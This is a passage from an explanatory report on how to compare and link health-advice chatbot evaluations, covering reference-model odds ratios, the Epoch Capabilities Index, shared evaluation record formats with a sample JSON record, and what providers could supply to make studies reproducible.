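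Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, made a similar comparison with 50 questions that patients had posted online. With GPT-5.3, 54% of the API's answers included a request for more information, compared with 76% of ChatGPT's. With GPT-5.4, the API's share was higher, at 77% compared with 52% for ChatGPT. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. But the diagnoses, tests and referrals in the answers differed only slightly more between the API and ChatGPT than between repeated runs of either.

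The differences can be larger where safety matters most. In a test of conversations about delusions, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. A hospital that wants to recommend a chatbot's website should therefore test at least a sample of the shared questions on the website itself.

### A reference model in every study

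Some teams need their own questions because their patients have a rare disease or speak a language that HealthBench covers poorly. They could still link their results if every team also put its questions to the same reference model. Graders would mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot and which from the reference model. The reference model would serve as the control group that most chatbot studies lack.

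The reference model has to be an open-weight model that each team runs on its own hardware, since hosted copies of open-weight models change too, as Chauvin and colleagues found. The teams also have to agree on the exact file, software and settings.

Suppose one team tests chatbot X on question set A, and another tests chatbot Y on question set B:

| Chatbot | Question set | Chatbot's score | Reference model's score | Odds ratio |
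|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 85% | 80% | 1.42 |
| Y | B | 75% | 60% | 2.00 |

The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The odds ratio compares the chatbot's odds with the reference model's:

X: (0.85/0.15) / (0.80/0.20) = 5.67/4 = 1.42

Y: (0.75/0.25) / (0.60/0.40) = 3/1.5 = 2.00

X has the higher raw score, but set A was also much easier for the reference model. Y did better relative to the reference model. Dividing 2.00 by 1.42 gives 1.41, so on the same questions Y's odds of a correct answer should be about 1.41 times X's. On set A, for example, Y should score 89%, compared with X's 85%. Reviewers of drug trials use the same reasoning when researchers have tested two drugs against placebo but never against each other.

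The calculation assumes that a chatbot's performance relative to the reference model doesn't depend on the question set, which could easily be false. Suppose set A is about first aid, and set B is full of questions about guidelines that changed last year. Y can search the web, but the reference model can't and learned only the old guidelines. Y then has a large advantage on set B that has nothing to do with first aid. On set A it might only match the reference model's 80%, in which case X is better and the adjusted ranking is wrong.

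The teams could test the assumption by swapping 20 or 30 questions or by running a second reference model on both sets. If the second model's odds ratio against the first is 1.5 on set A and 0.7 on set B, the sets test different abilities and the teams shouldn't link them this way.

There are also some statistical problems:

- The estimate combines the random error in four scores. With 100 questions in each set and no adjustment for pairing, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.41 runs from about 0.54 to 3.7. It would take about 760 questions in each set for an estimate of this size to exclude 1.
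- The choice of scale can matter. If X scored 95% against the reference model's 90%, and Y scored 65% against 50%, X would have the higher odds ratio (2.11 against 1.86) but Y would have the larger lead in percentage points.
- A constant advantage can look different in different sets. Suppose Y doubles the reference model's odds on every question. If all the questions are equally hard, the odds ratio for the whole set is 2.00. If the reference model has a 50% chance on half of them and a 90% chance on the rest, the ratio is 1.79.

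A reference model should still correct for large differences in question difficulty, which raw percentages don't account for. It also cancels some of the difference in strictness between graders. Flathers and colleagues, like Dixit and Hosseini, found that model rankings changed little or not at all when a new grader or rubric changed the scores. Rankings are less dependable when the prompt or access route changes, so each team should give the reference model the same wording and answer format as the chatbot.

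### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, links many benchmarks without relying on a single reference model. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken tests B and C, their results on B connect all three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

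score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4o would score 33% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

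The team started with 1,324 actual scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then adjusted C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would have too few links to the others.

Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The public index, which now uses 41 benchmarks, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores on the index. Epoch AI notes that a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive.

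The formula relies on a looser version of the assumption used to compare X and Y. The logarithm of the odds ratio between two models is α times the difference in their capabilities. If α is the same for every benchmark, so is the odds ratio. The ECI lets α vary, so the size of a model's lead can differ between benchmarks, but the more capable model should still lead on all of them.

Real models don't always follow this pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that includes images. Some Gemini models did the reverse. The formula still explained about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

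The index also inherits problems from the scores that go into it. Developers can choose which results to publish, or can train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI reduces the first problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

A general index is a poor substitute for a test of health advice. Flathers and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored lower on mental health conversations than the models the researchers treated as their predecessors, despite gains on general benchmarks. Epoch AI has separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but not for health. Building a health index would require a group of identified chatbots, each tested on several health benchmarks. Studies that name only "ChatGPT" can't be used to link benchmarks in this way.

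### A record for one run

Linking results on this scale requires records that software can read. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong without them. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test include both 63.7 and 48.8, because the teams used different testing software. The paper's shared format records who produced a result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A separate file can hold the individual questions and answers. Contributors can submit incomplete records, so older results can be included.

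OpenEval focuses on individual answers and already holds more than 8 million of them. Its records include the exact input, the settings, the output, and the rubric and model used for grading.

A health study could combine features of both formats. This is a minimal record for the seventh question in the clinic's original study:

```json
{
  "run_id": "clinic-q07-run1",
  "product": "ChatGPT, free account",
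  "model_name_shown": "GPT-5.2",
  "snapshot": "not visible",
  "access_route": "public website",
  "queried_at": "2026-03-03T10:42Z",
  "country": "UK",
  "temperature": "not visible",
  "hidden_instructions": "not visible",
  "web_search": "on",
  "question_set": "clinic-30, version 1",
  "question_id": "q07",
  "prompt": "My throat has been very sore for three days. What should I do?",
  "earlier_runs_in_chat": ["q01", "q02", "q03", "q04", "q05", "q06"],
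  "answer_file": "answers/q07-run1.txt",
  "scale": "1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)",
  "reference_standard": "graders' own judgement",
  "grades": [
    {"grader": "doctor-1", "blinded": false, "score": 4},
    {"grader": "doctor-2", "blinded": false, "score": 5}
  ],
  "reference_model_run": "not done"
}
```

"Not visible" means that the clinic had no way to find out the temperature, whereas a blank might mean that someone forgot to record it.

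The clinic can still fill in the last line, because the reference model is a fixed file and the staff can give it the same 30 questions a year later. The doctors would then have to grade its answers and the saved ChatGPT answers together, in case their standards had changed.

Chatbots that choose between several models are harder to describe. A reviewer of the *Every Eval Ever* format asked about them, and EvalEval's *Review summary* records a plan to cover them later. For now, each record is designed to describe a single model.

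### What providers would have to supply

The clinic can't replace "not visible" with real values unless OpenAI helps. Three changes would make the most difference.

One option is a fixed snapshot of the whole product, including the hidden instructions, filters and search settings that patients get. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers to offer an API that reproduces the consumer version. The provider would apply its instructions without having to reveal them. Search results would still change, so the provider would also need to save the pages the chatbot used.

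Providers could also publish a dated notice whenever they change any part of the product, including the rules that decide which model answers. Better still, they could attach to each answer a code that changes whenever the system does. The clinic could then check whether all 30 answers came from the same version.

The third is keeping old versions available. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, but it was gone from the menu when they returned in August. Yau and colleagues published their emergency study eleven months after running its queries, so keeping each version for two years would leave other teams about a year to repeat a study like it. This would cost money, and providers may not want to keep serving a model with known safety problems. They could give access only to researchers, or run submitted questions on the old version themselves.

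### Old models and uniform tests

One objection to this work is that evidence about retired models is worthless. By the time a paper appears, patients may be using a newer chatbot, which may not make the same mistakes.

The objection is right that a parent deciding whether to trust a chatbot today shouldn't rely on a percentage from a model that no longer exists. But newer models don't always give better health advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found no improvement in safety as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's models, and the results on mental health conversations suggest the same pattern. People may have asked the newer models harder questions, so the first finding doesn't prove that the models failed to improve, but it does make it unwise to assume that an upgrade has fixed a known failure.

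Old answers are also needed to find out whether chatbots are improving. If the clinic archived its questions and answers, it could test the new model on the same questions and have the doctors grade the old and new answers mixed together. A study that preserved only a result such as "80% accurate" can't be used this way, and the objection applies to it almost in full.

Another objection is that uniform tests would narrow research. If every team used HealthBench, developers would train for it, and failures it doesn't cover might go unnoticed. A shared test can also spread a mistake. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed how much a fixed answer format can change the apparent rate of missed emergencies, and a hundred studies using the same format would share the distortion. Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive and cautious answers, and that it doesn't capture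 the back-and-forth that clinicians expect from an assistant.

Teams don't have to share everything. They can keep a common record and still ask whatever they want, and with a reference model they can write all their own questions. A clinic for rare diseases could spend most of its effort on problems that no standard test includes and still produce a result that others can use.

However, the more the question sets differ, the less likely a model's performance relative to the reference model is to carry over from one set to another. Teams with unusual questions would benefit from adding 20 or 30 shared ones, which is enough to reveal a large mismatch while leaving most of the study for their own.
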